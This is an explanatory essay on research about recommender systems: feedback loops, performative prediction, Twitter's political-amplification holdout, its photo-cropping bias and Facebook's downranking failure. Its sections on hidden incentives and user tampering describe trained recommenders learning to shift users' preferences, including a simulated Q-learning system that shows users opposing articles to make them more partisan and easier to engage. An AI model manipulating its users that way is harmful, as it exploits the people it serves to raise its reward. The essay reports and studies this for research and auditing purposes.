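Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied when a user's interest drifts without limit, which they call degeneracy. They describe her interest in an item by a number, μ, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she does not. In their simplest model, each showing changes the number as follows:

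next μ = (1 + k) × current μ + b

If k is positive, interest compounds with each showing. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and to 117 after fifty. If k is slightly negative, perhaps because people tire of the item, interest settles at a fixed level no matter how often the system shows the item. Whether a recommender is harmless can therefore depend on the kind of user.

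Jiang and colleagues also proved a result for interest that changes partly by chance. Interest will eventually pass any limit if it always has some chance of rising further when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling further when it is below that level. These conditions are mild, but the theorem puts no bound on how long the drift takes, and it could take longer than anyone uses the app. For interest to pass every limit and never return, the steps must have a maximum size and the average push outward must stay above some minimum.

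A simulation compared how fast a user's interests drifted under different ways of choosing items. The user saw five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. A click moved her interest in an item slightly, and a showing without a click moved it by the same amount in the other direction. Her interests drifted fastest when the system picked the items that clicks reinforced most strongly, and next fastest when it knew her current interests exactly and showed her the top five. Drift was slower under two standard algorithms that had to learn her interests by exploring, and slowest when items were chosen at random. Better predictions, which most recommender teams work toward, therefore made the drift faster.

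When Jiang and colleagues added a little random exploration to the perfectly informed system, drift sped up because the system came across items in which the user's interest could grow faster. Larger amounts of randomness slowed drift down.

Adding items over time was a more dependable remedy for systems that explored. With a fixed pool, the system has to show at least one item again and again, but if the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it repeats any item. At that rate of growth, the drift stopped or nearly stopped under both exploring algorithms. It continued under the two systems with perfect information, which kept concentrating on the most strongly reinforced items. A large video platform constantly gains new items, but they can reduce drift only if the system shows them.

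### How selection can reward a change in users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed why training a recommender only on immediate reactions may not remove the incentive to change users that long-run reward creates. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues note that the same can happen in any system trained on human feedback, which now includes chatbots.

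"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that training reveals to the system. A short-sighted learner's training signal leaves out the later benefit of changing its users, so that incentive stays hidden. But engineers often add an outer procedure that chooses among learners, which can reveal it. Population-based training, for example, runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts their settings. If a learner happens to change its surroundings in a way that improves its later results, it scores better at the next comparison and the procedure copies it.

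Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should defect, and REINFORCE did so when used alone. When population-based training chose among many such learners, they often cooperated, although each was still trained only on the current round's reward.

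Another algorithm, Q-learning, failed the same test without an outer procedure. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last move, it credited its current cooperation with points that its previous cooperation had earned. The game has no users, so these results do not depend on any theory about them.

The researchers then built a simple simulation of a news recommender. Showing an article increased the user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the makeup of the audience change faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that users would change in any case, so the result shows only that outer selection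 can speed up the change.

A company could reproduce this selection without population-based training by running several versions of a recommender for two months and keeping the one with the most engagement at the end. Each version would have two months to affect its own users, so the comparison would favor any version that made its users engage more. This effect may be too small to matter in practice, but training each version only on immediate clicks would not rule it out.

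Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating learners among environments, so that no learner collects the later benefits of its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but did not work well in the toy recommender.

### When predictions change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) set out a general theory of models that affect the outcomes they predict. One of its examples, with numbers added here, shows what retraining does. Suppose that, without the system's influence, 60% of one group of users and 40% of an equally large second group would click on a video. The system's prediction for each group then moves that group's click rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. A prediction of 60% for the first group would therefore raise its click rate to 62%.

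The first model predicts a 60% click rate for the first group. After the company deploys it, 62% click. The next model predicts 62%, and 62.4% click. After more rounds, the predicted and actual rates are both 62.5%, and retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

But it does not have the lowest possible error. A model that predicts 66.7% for the first group and 33.3% for the second has a slightly smaller average squared error, even though only 63.3% of the first group then click. The exaggerated predictions push click rates further from 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict, and this reduces the error slightly more than the exaggeration increases it. This is a small version of what Russell described. Ordinary retraining does not find the exaggerating model, because each round treats the latest data as fixed and ignores the model's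 influence on them. A procedure that searched for the model with the lowest error after deployment would find it.

The general theory writes θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. Each retraining chooses the parameters that would have done best on the data from the previous model. The process settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The curvature γ, which here is not the discount factor, measures how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from the best ones. The smoothness β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change when the parameters or the data change. So people must not react too strongly to changes in the model, and the error must rise steeply enough around a single best model.

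When the condition holds, each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its initial value. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge. In an extreme case from the paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

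Later work refines the condition. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can tolerate a stronger reaction if the model influences only part of the data. For example, ε can be twice as large if at least half of the data is independent of the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails, and large neural networks generally lack the required curvature. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives guarantees for some types of error without this curvature.

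The theorem assumes no particular psychology, but it requires a value for ε, which cannot be derived from the mathematics. Stability is also a weak guarantee for users, because it means only that retraining has stopped changing the model. By then, their interests may have changed considerably.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call Russell's concern "user tampering." Under their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The definition excludes systems that change users without having learned to exploit the change.

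They demonstrated it in a simulation with 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Each article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each choice.

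The system learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist articles, and their clicks revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which made the users more partisan. In the second half, it showed them the left-wing articles that they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation did not allow it to polarize the centrist user, who mostly received centrist articles. The strategy also worked on users who were not in the training data.

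A much simpler policy earned about the same reward. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then kept showing whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy when a far less manipulative one was nearly as good. But tampering therefore gained the system very little, and a small gain is hard to detect in noisy data about real people. They deliberately chose a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, whereas the versions that large platforms use have no such guarantee.

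The strategy also depends on the assumption that opposing views make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite field research that found this effect, but they greatly simplified it. If opposing views made people more moderate, the second phase would lose clicks and gain nothing in return.

### Penalizing preference shift

Carroll and colleagues proposed checking for such effects before a company deploys a new system. A model trained on the company's logged data estimates how each user's preferences change, and engineers can then use it to simulate how a new recommender would affect those preferences.

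Deciding which changes are unwanted is the harder step. Carroll and colleagues compare the simulated changes with two reference points that they consider fairly safe: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if she saw random items, a rough substitute for having no recommender. They score the items she chose by her current preferences and by each reference, and use the sum of the three scores as the training objective.

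They tested this on simulated users with these results:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted system, but the items users ended up choosing had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted system moved users toward the same tastes, though less strongly.

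The penalized version scored highest on the sum, as expected, since it was trained to maximize it. But engagement was 30% lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, though Facebook's caution over reshares suggests that few companies would agree.

In practice, a company would not know its users' true preferences and would have to rely on the estimates. In the simulation, the estimates overstated the ordinary system's sum, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33. Its estimated sum was still well below the penalized system's, so the method could work as a warning even when its figures are wrong.

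As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, they set up the experiment so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change users. They gave the simulated users two regions of taste in which their choices became more predictable, and the system moved them toward one of these regions. The method also has to assume how preferences lead to choices, because nobody observes preferences directly. The penalty applies to welcome changes too, such as a listener's growing fondness for jazz.

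### Simulations that start from real data

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of user choices, starting from real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and the real listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They trained eight recommenders on each dataset and retrained them every month of the simulation. They also varied how often the simulated users followed recommendations, from never to always.

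By the end, people who followed recommendations more often generally spread their consumption more evenly. The effect was strong on Last.fm and mild on Amazon. Overall demand on Amazon still became more concentrated. The Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration, is 0 if all items sell equally and approaches 1 if a single item accounts for all sales. Under one recommender, it rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Overall concentration changed much less on Last.fm.

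The variety of each person's purchases and the concentration of overall sales can increase together. Suppose three people each buy six units of a different product, so that each product has a third of all sales. A recommender then leads all three to replace half of their purchases with coffee. Each person now buys two products instead of one, but coffee has half of all sales.

People can also spread their time more evenly without discovering more. Under one recommender on Last.fm, listeners mostly divided their time more evenly among artists they already knew.

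Barlacchi and colleagues call the rise in individual variety "illusory" because variety fell steadily over the two simulated years at every rate of adoption. But it fell even when nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the whole explanation. The model's assumptions about users probably explain part of the decline. When simulated people chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from their own past purchases and another 40% from generally popular items, which makes repetition likely. Comparing users who followed recommendations with users who did not gives better evidence of the recommender's effect, though only within this model.

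Field experiments have not settled the question. Barlacchi and colleagues cite some in which recommendations broadened individual choices but concentrated demand, and others in which recommendations narrowed individual choices.

### What evidence would show it

None of these studies shows that a deployed recommender shifted its users' preferences because training rewarded the shift. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

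There are good reasons to doubt that a recommender can learn to change its users. A feed is only one influence on what people want, alongside family, work and other media. A system that learns from logs has trouble linking a recommendation to a click weeks later, and one that optimizes only for short-term results doesn't count that click at all. In the 2025 experiment on a YouTube-like site, recommendations had little effect on policy views, although participants used the site only briefly. The Chinese platform's bedtime videos raised late-night use for weeks, but they may have revealed an existing taste for celebrities instead of creating one.

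But these doubts apply mainly to learned manipulation. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, preferences drifted even when the system simply showed people what they already liked. A company could therefore narrow its users' interests without using reinforcement learning.

To establish Russell's claim, a company would first have to show that users' preferences changed. It could randomly assign some users to a recommender that optimizes long-run reward and others to one that optimizes the next click. After several months, it would show both groups the same randomly chosen items. Differences in their choices then could not be due to differences in what they were being shown at the time, as they could in an ordinary feed. The company would also have to account for users who quit, because a recommender can make its audience more predictable by driving some users away.

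It would then have to show that the reward caused the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition suggests retraining the same system without the link between a recommendation and the user's later behavior. To do this, engineers could lower the discount factor, or regularly move users between versions so that no version benefits from the people it has changed. If the change then disappeared, the reward would be the likely cause.

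The logs could also provide a clue, because a system that exploits such a shift would show some people items it predicts they will reject, then items that earn more because of the change. Exploration looks similar at first, but continuing it serves little purpose once the system can reliably predict that a user dislikes something. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the system showed users the most opposing articles after it had learned their leanings.

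These tests require the system's predictions at the time, the probability of each choice, and control over who gets which version. Outside researchers rarely have any of these. Companies have or could get all three, but their usual A/B tests measure engagement, and a system that had made its users' tastes more profitable would score well.

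## What Twitter and Facebook found from the inside, 2020 to 2022

When Twitter introduced a home timeline ranked by machine learning in 2016, it left a randomly chosen 1% of accounts worldwide on the old version, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. This holdout group was still in place in 2020, when nearly two million of its accounts were active each day.

The company wanted a baseline for monitoring and improving its ranking. It kept the holdout's reactions out of the ranking models' training data but regularly tested the models' predictions against those reactions. This is a stronger check than comparing predictions with the ordinary log, because people in the holdout also saw posts that the models would have placed too low for most users to reach.

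In November 2019, researchers at Twitter had the idea of using the holdout to study the social effects of the ranking. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared it with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. A party's reach was the number of users who saw at least one tweet by its politicians on a given day. Its amplification was:

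amplification = (reach in the ranked group / (4 × reach in the holdout) − 1) × 100%

The 4 corrects for the ranked group's larger size. (The exact formula also adds one user to each reach to avoid dividing by zero.) If a party reaches 1,000 people in the holdout and 8,000 in the ranked group, its amplification is 8,000/(4 × 1,000) − 1, or 100%, which means a person with the ranked timeline was twice as likely to see the party's tweets as a person in the holdout. A value of 0% means the ranking made no difference, and a negative value means it reduced the party's reach.

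### Which parties the ranking favored

Huszár and colleagues identified 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries and measured their reach from April 1 to August 15, 2020. The ranking amplified all the major parties, in some cases by more than 200%. In Canada, it amplified the Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167%. In the United Kingdom, it amplified Labour by 112% and the Conservatives by 176%. The main right-wing party also had a smaller but statistically significant advantage over the main left-wing party in the United States, Japan, France and Spain. Germany was the only country where the difference was not significant.

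The gap in Canada and Britain remained when the researchers left out prime ministers and other prominent officials, so those politicians did not account for it. The ranking favored the governing party in Britain but the opposition in Canada, so it did not consistently favor whoever was in power. Far-left and far-right parties generally received less amplification than moderate ones, which is evidence that the ranking did not favor political extremes, at least among elected politicians.

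The ranking did not amplify individual right-wing politicians significantly more than left-wing ones. This is compatible with the result for parties because politicians from the same party can reach the same people. Suppose a left-wing party and a right-wing party each have two politicians, and each politician reaches 100 people in the holdout and 200 in a ranked group of the same size. All four politicians have an amplification of 100%. In the holdout, nobody sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 200 people. If the ranking shows both left-wing politicians to the same 200 people, their party still reaches 200, an amplification of 0%. If it shows the two right-wing politicians to different people, their party reaches 400, an amplification of 100%.

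The study also covered about 100 million tweets with links to American news outlets. The differences here were smaller and depended on which ratings of the outlets' political slant the researchers used. Under one set of ratings, the ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and partisan outlets on the right slightly more than those on the left.

In October 2021, Twitter published the results and said it had established what its ranking amplified but not why, which was "a significantly more difficult question to answer". It said it would need to find the cause before deciding what, if anything, to change. One possible cause is that parties use Twitter differently. If right-wing politicians' tweets drew more replies, a system that predicts replies would amplify them without taking account of politics. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rabble-Rousers in the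 New King's Court* that a right-leaning advantage in early 2023 disappeared once they controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk.

The holdout could not identify the cause because it compared the whole ranking system with no ranking. To find the cause, engineers would have had to change one part at a time, such as the weight of predicted replies, for separate random groups of users.

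No one knows when the skew began. If it was present from the start, almost four years passed before anyone measured it, although Twitter had been collecting the necessary data all along. The public learned of it more than a year after the measurements. Several departments, including public policy and communications, had to approve the paper, and Huszár and colleagues report that none asked for changes.

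### What a long holdout can measure

Changing how a social network ranks content takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects the experience of several technology companies. If half of the remaining effect then appears each month, a two-week test would show 29% of the total and a three-month test would show 88%.

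People's reactions to a change may also shift as they get used to it. Some try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, while others need weeks to learn how to use it. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes these as the two main ways users' learning changes a test's result over time.

Short tests also include too many heavy users. Suppose 100 heavy users open an app every day and 900 other people open it once every ten days. On any one day, about 190 people open it, and more than half are heavy users, although heavy users are only a tenth of the total. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) shows that doubling the length of a test usually only halves this bias.

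Even so, *SQR* (2018), a paper on how companies should introduce new features, reports that most long holdouts end without anyone learning anything, and recommends starting one only with a clear objective. Twitter's experience suggests a drawback of this advice, because its holdout was most informative about a question that the researchers raised more than three years after the holdout began.

### Interference, adaptation and departures

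The holdout was random, but ranking could still affect what its users saw. When someone with the ranked timeline retweeted a politician, the retweet could appear in the timeline of a follower in the holdout. Such interference can make the measured effect of ranking too small. For example, if a party would reach 10% of users without any ranking and 20% with it, its true amplification is 100%. If retweets from users with the ranked timeline raise the party's reach in the holdout to 12.5%, its measured amplification is only 60% (20/12.5 − 1).

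Huszár and colleagues therefore thought their figures probably understated the ranking's effect. That is plausible for each party's own amplification, but the effect of interference on the gap between parties is less clear. If people retweeted one party more than the other, interference would have hidden more of that party's amplification. People in the holdout still received personalized recommendations elsewhere on Twitter, including in search, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow.

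A holdout also doesn't measure how ranking changes what people post, such as the harsher campaigning that European parties blamed on Facebook's ranking. If politicians on Twitter adapted to the ranked timeline in the same way, their tweets reached users in the holdout too, only in a different order.

The measurement can also be skewed when people stop using the product. Suppose the newest-first timeline led 10% of the active people in the holdout to stop opening Twitter. If both timelines showed a party equally often to the remaining users, that party would reach 10% fewer people in the holdout than expected and would appear to be amplified by 11%. The formula does not correct for this, because it uses a fixed ratio of four to one between the groups, however many people in each are active.

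Such departures would inflate every party's figure by the same proportion, unless people with one political leaning were more likely to leave. They could hardly explain the gap between the Canadian parties. They would matter more for the news results, where the amplification of left-wing outlets was only 10.5% or 12%, depending on which ratings were used.

### How many users a holdout needs

Small effects require large groups because chance differences between people can easily hide them. A common rule for two groups of equal size is:

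number of users in each group ≈ 16 × variance / (difference to detect)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For something a person either does or does not do, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people who do it.

Suppose 20% of users write a reply in a given week, and a company wants to detect a 1% fall in that share, to 19.8%. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the difference is 0.002, so each group needs 16 × 0.16 / 0.002² = 640,000 people. Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many people per group.

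Rare events are much harder to study. If only 1% of users see a certain kind of harmful post in a week, a 1% change in that number is a difference of 0.01 percentage points, and the rule gives about 16 million people per group. Making the ranked group four times as large as the holdout, as Twitter did, would reduce the number needed in the holdout to about ten million, which is still five times the number of people active in Twitter's holdout each day. To enlarge the holdout, the company has to give more people a product that it considers worse.

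Twitter's political effects were large enough to detect with far fewer people. But Huszár and colleagues included only countries with at least 100,000 accounts in the holdout, which ruled out Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands. They also excluded India, Brazil, Mexico and other large countries because they could not find reliable lists of enough legislators' accounts. These two requirements left most countries out of the study, even though the holdout was worldwide.

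### A photo-cropping model that passed its first test

Twitter may also have missed a bias in another model because the sample was too small. In 2018 it began using machine learning to crop photos to fit the timeline. Like a recommender system, the model affected what people saw, but it selected the part of a photo they saw first instead of selecting posts. It learned from records of people's eye movements as they looked at pictures. It scored each point in a photo by how likely people were to look there, and the software cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point.

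Twitter had tested the model before using it, as the company explained in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Engineers combined photos of two faces, such as a white person's and a Black person's, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each pair of groups and found no racial or gender bias.

In September 2020, Twitter users began posting examples of the crop showing a lighter-skinned person and cutting out a darker-skinned one. The model had been in use for 20 to 33 months by then. A few striking photos could not establish a general pattern, so Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a larger version of the company's test, using photos of celebrities and making 10,000 comparisons for each pair of groups.

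Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported that the company's image-cropping model chose white people over Black people 54% of the time and women over men 58% of the time. It chose white women over Black women in 57% of comparisons and white men over Black men in 52%. The gap was widest between white women and Black men, where the model chose the woman about 64% of the time.

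With 200 trials, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a result of 54% could easily be due to chance. If the true rate were 54%, a test of that size would detect the bias only about one time in five. With 10,000 trials, the margin is one percentage point.

Yee and colleagues suspected that the model favored high contrast, such as light skin against a dark background, though they considered this explanation speculative. When they scored each photo separately instead of placing two side by side, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, so the surroundings evidently mattered. They also criticized always cropping around the highest-scoring point. Even with scores as close as 0.51 and 0.49, the higher-scoring face appears every time anyone shares the photo.

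Users had also complained that crops focused on women's bodies. The researchers checked 100 photos of women and 100 of men and found at most three in each group that were cropped away from the head, usually around something like the number on a sports jersey. They found no systematic focus on women's bodies, though a sample of 100 could miss a rare problem.

In May 2021, rather than correct the model, Twitter began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped in its mobile apps because it had concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. Its own study had tested only for race and gender. In August, the company offered prizes to outsiders who could find further problems. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, entrants found that the model favored slimmer and younger faces, rarely chose people with white hair in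 group photos, and favored English over Arabic script in memes.

### Facebook's failed downranking

In October 2021, posts from accounts that had repeatedly shared misinformation began to spread more widely in Facebook's News Feed. Engineers noticed the increase as soon as it was visible but could not explain it. Facebook's system should have downranked these posts, which outside fact-checkers had reviewed. Instead, views of these accounts rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to a leaked internal document described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022).

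The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022, about five months after they first noticed the problem. During that period, the system also failed to downrank probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Facebook treated the failure as a high-priority incident, one level below its most serious category.

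According to the internal report, the fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. This helps explain why it was hard to find, because an engineer who examined only that October's changes would have missed it. The fault was detected very soon after its first visible effect, but about two years or more after it was introduced.

The report called the incident a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that up to half of News Feed views had been open to "integrity risks". That does not mean half of the posts people saw were harmful. Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company, Meta, confirmed the incident but described it as much smaller. He said the company had detected "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. He blamed an unspecified software bug and said it had no meaningful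 long-term effect on the company's metrics. The bug did not affect posts that Facebook's systems judged bad enough to delete.

Osborne also said that only a "very small" number of posts were eligible for such changes in rank. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, pointed out that Osborne offered no data to support this. Both descriptions may be accurate. A fault can affect the ranking behind half of all views while changing the position of only a few posts, and something rare can increase by 30% and still be rare. Without the number of extra views, nobody outside the company can tell how much harm the failure did.

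For the same reason, engagement figures would not have revealed it. Suppose that out of every 10,000 views, 20 are of posts the company wants to downrank. People react to 10% of those and to 8% of all others, which gives 800.4 reactions. Downranking then fails, and views of the unwanted posts rise by 30%, to 26, replacing six ordinary views. The total becomes 800.52, an increase of 0.015%. That is too small to stand out from normal daily variation, and anyone who noticed it would take it for an improvement.

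The assumption that people react more to unwanted posts comes from Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even if they later say they did not like it. Downranking is meant to counteract that tendency, so engagement can rise when downranking fails.

A company can detect such a failure if it separately counts views of the posts it means to downrank. This count can also fail if it relies on the same software as the downranking. If a classifier stops recognizing violent posts, for example, the system stops both downranking and counting them. The misinformation surge may have been easier to see because outside fact-checkers had labeled the posts.

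Facebook has also used a holdout of the opposite kind from Twitter's. *Evaluating for the long term* describes a "minimal integrity holdout", a random group of users whose feeds Facebook ranked with fewer measures of quality. When downranking works, people in the holdout should see more unwanted posts than everyone else. If it fails for everyone else, the gap should shrink, even if the total amount of harmful material on the platform is rising or falling for other reasons. The comparison would still require correct labels and a holdout large enough to measure rare posts.

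### The monitoring teams after 2022

Twitter's machine learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, was responsible for finding out why the company's systems treated people differently and correcting any unfairness. Two of the three researchers on the cropping study belonged to the team. In the fall of 2022, the team hurried to publish its remaining work because members expected Musk to cut the team when he bought the company. About a week after he took over, Twitter dismissed all but one member, according to former employees whose accounts Business Insider summarized. Twitter also disbanded its human rights team, which had investigated abuse against journalists and activists, Gizmodo (2022) reported.

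It is not publicly known whether the newest-first holdout survived. Some political monitoring continued for a time, or at least the code for it remained. The part of its ranking code that Twitter released in March 2023 contained labels for tweets by prominent Democrats, prominent Republicans and Musk. Sol Messing of NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics concluded that Twitter was recording how often its systems showed tweets from each group, apparently to check whether new features affected the two parties equally.

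According to Fortune (2023), Musk said he had not known about the labels and that the system "definitely shouldn't be dividing people into Republicans and Democrats". Twitter then deleted the code from the public release. If it also stopped recording the figures internally, which the deletion does not show, it lost a simple way to notice the kind of skew that Huszár and colleagues had found.

Messing also saw a risk in using such figures to decide which features to launch. Conservative accounts tended to share more misinformation, so a feature that reduced misinformation could affect Republicans more and fail a test of equal treatment. Facebook's policy staff had raised much the same objection to several proposals.

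Meta also laid off 11,000 people, or 13% of its staff, in November 2022. VentureBeat reported that the layoffs included a 50-person machine learning research team called Probability, where nine people worked on ranking and recommendations. Nothing links that team to finding or fixing the downranking fault, so its closure does not show that Facebook became less able to detect another one.

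## Experiments and audits by outside researchers, 2023 to 2026

Twitter's holdout showed which politicians the ranking favored but did not measure users' opinions. Since 2023, academics have published several experiments that measured both what people saw and what they thought. In some, a company changed people's feeds as part of a joint project. In others, researchers paid users to change a setting, or reordered posts in users' browsers without the company's help.

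### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta ran experiments with outside academics. Meta did not pay them and could not block publication, and the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds from September 24 to December 23, 2020. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

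During the same three months, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether echo chambers make people more partisan. For a random subset of 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers downranked all posts from friends, groups and pages that Facebook's classifier placed on the user's own political side. These posts made up 36.2% of what the subset saw, compared with 53.7% for the other users. Posts from the other side increased modestly, and posts from politically neutral sources increased more.

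Surveys after the election found no measurable change in eight outcomes, including hostility toward the other party and belief in false claims. The experiment was precise enough to rule out average changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it were 20 points on a 100-point scale, the experiment would rule out average changes of 2.4 points or more.

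One possible reason for the lack of an effect is that most people see little politics on Facebook. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and a little over half of them came from like-minded sources. Cutting the like-minded political posts by a third would remove only about one in 80 posts from that feed.

A large effect on a minority can also produce only a small average effect. If the change made one person in five less hostile by half a standard deviation and affected nobody else, the average effect would be 0.1 standard deviations, too small for this experiment to rule out. Nyhan and colleagues found no differences by ideology, political knowledge or earlier exposure, but any people affected might have had something else in common.

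*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) used data on all active American adults on the two platforms. It found that the average user saw little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that a small share of users accounted for much of the exposure. The paper's experiment, which lasted several months, found no effect on attitudes.

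### Emergency measures in the comparison group

An experiment on a feed needs a stable comparison group, but Meta changed the ranking while these experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed, but they did not report these changes, so a reader could take this result as a description of how Facebook normally ranked posts.

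Bagchi and colleagues checked this with a separate dataset from Meta of view counts for links to news sites. Untrustworthy sites' share of views fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021.

By a rough calculation, the objection weakens the result but does not reverse it. The lower share began on November 3, so it covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency measures caused the entire drop, they reduced the ranked feed's average share of untrustworthy content over the whole experiment by about 13%. Without them, that share would have been about 32% lower than in the newest-first feed, instead of 41% lower. Even if the measures had applied on all 91 days, the share under ordinary ranking would still have been 22% lower.

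The calculation combines two definitions of "untrustworthy", since Bagchi and colleagues rated websites while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated violations. The timing of the drop is only circumstantial evidence that the measures caused it. If more election misinformation was circulating at the time, the measures' effect may have been larger than 24%.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that their results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used", but Bagchi and colleagues objected that the ranking had changed during the experiment. The change also affects the finding about attitudes, because the experiment compared a newest-first feed with one ranked more cautiously than usual, and Facebook's ordinary ranking might have influenced people differently. In the echo-chamber experiment, both groups presumably had the emergency ranking, so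 the comparison between them is still fair, but the result may not apply to normal times.

The academics had registered their analysis plans in advance, but no rule required Meta to register changes to its ranking. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what they did. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company that knows researchers are studying it could improve its ranking until the study ends. They do not accuse Meta of doing so, and the election gave the company an obvious reason of its own to change the ranking.

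### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found a gap between what Twitter's ranking showed people and what those people said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

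The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked timeline to make people happier and less angry, since Twitter would want them to return.

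Overall, participants were slightly more likely to want tweets like the ranked ones, but they liked the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the political tweets in the newest-first timeline. In Twitter's own experiments, the ranked timeline had made people spend more time on the site. A company that monitored only time spent would therefore have judged the ranked timeline a success, including its political tweets.

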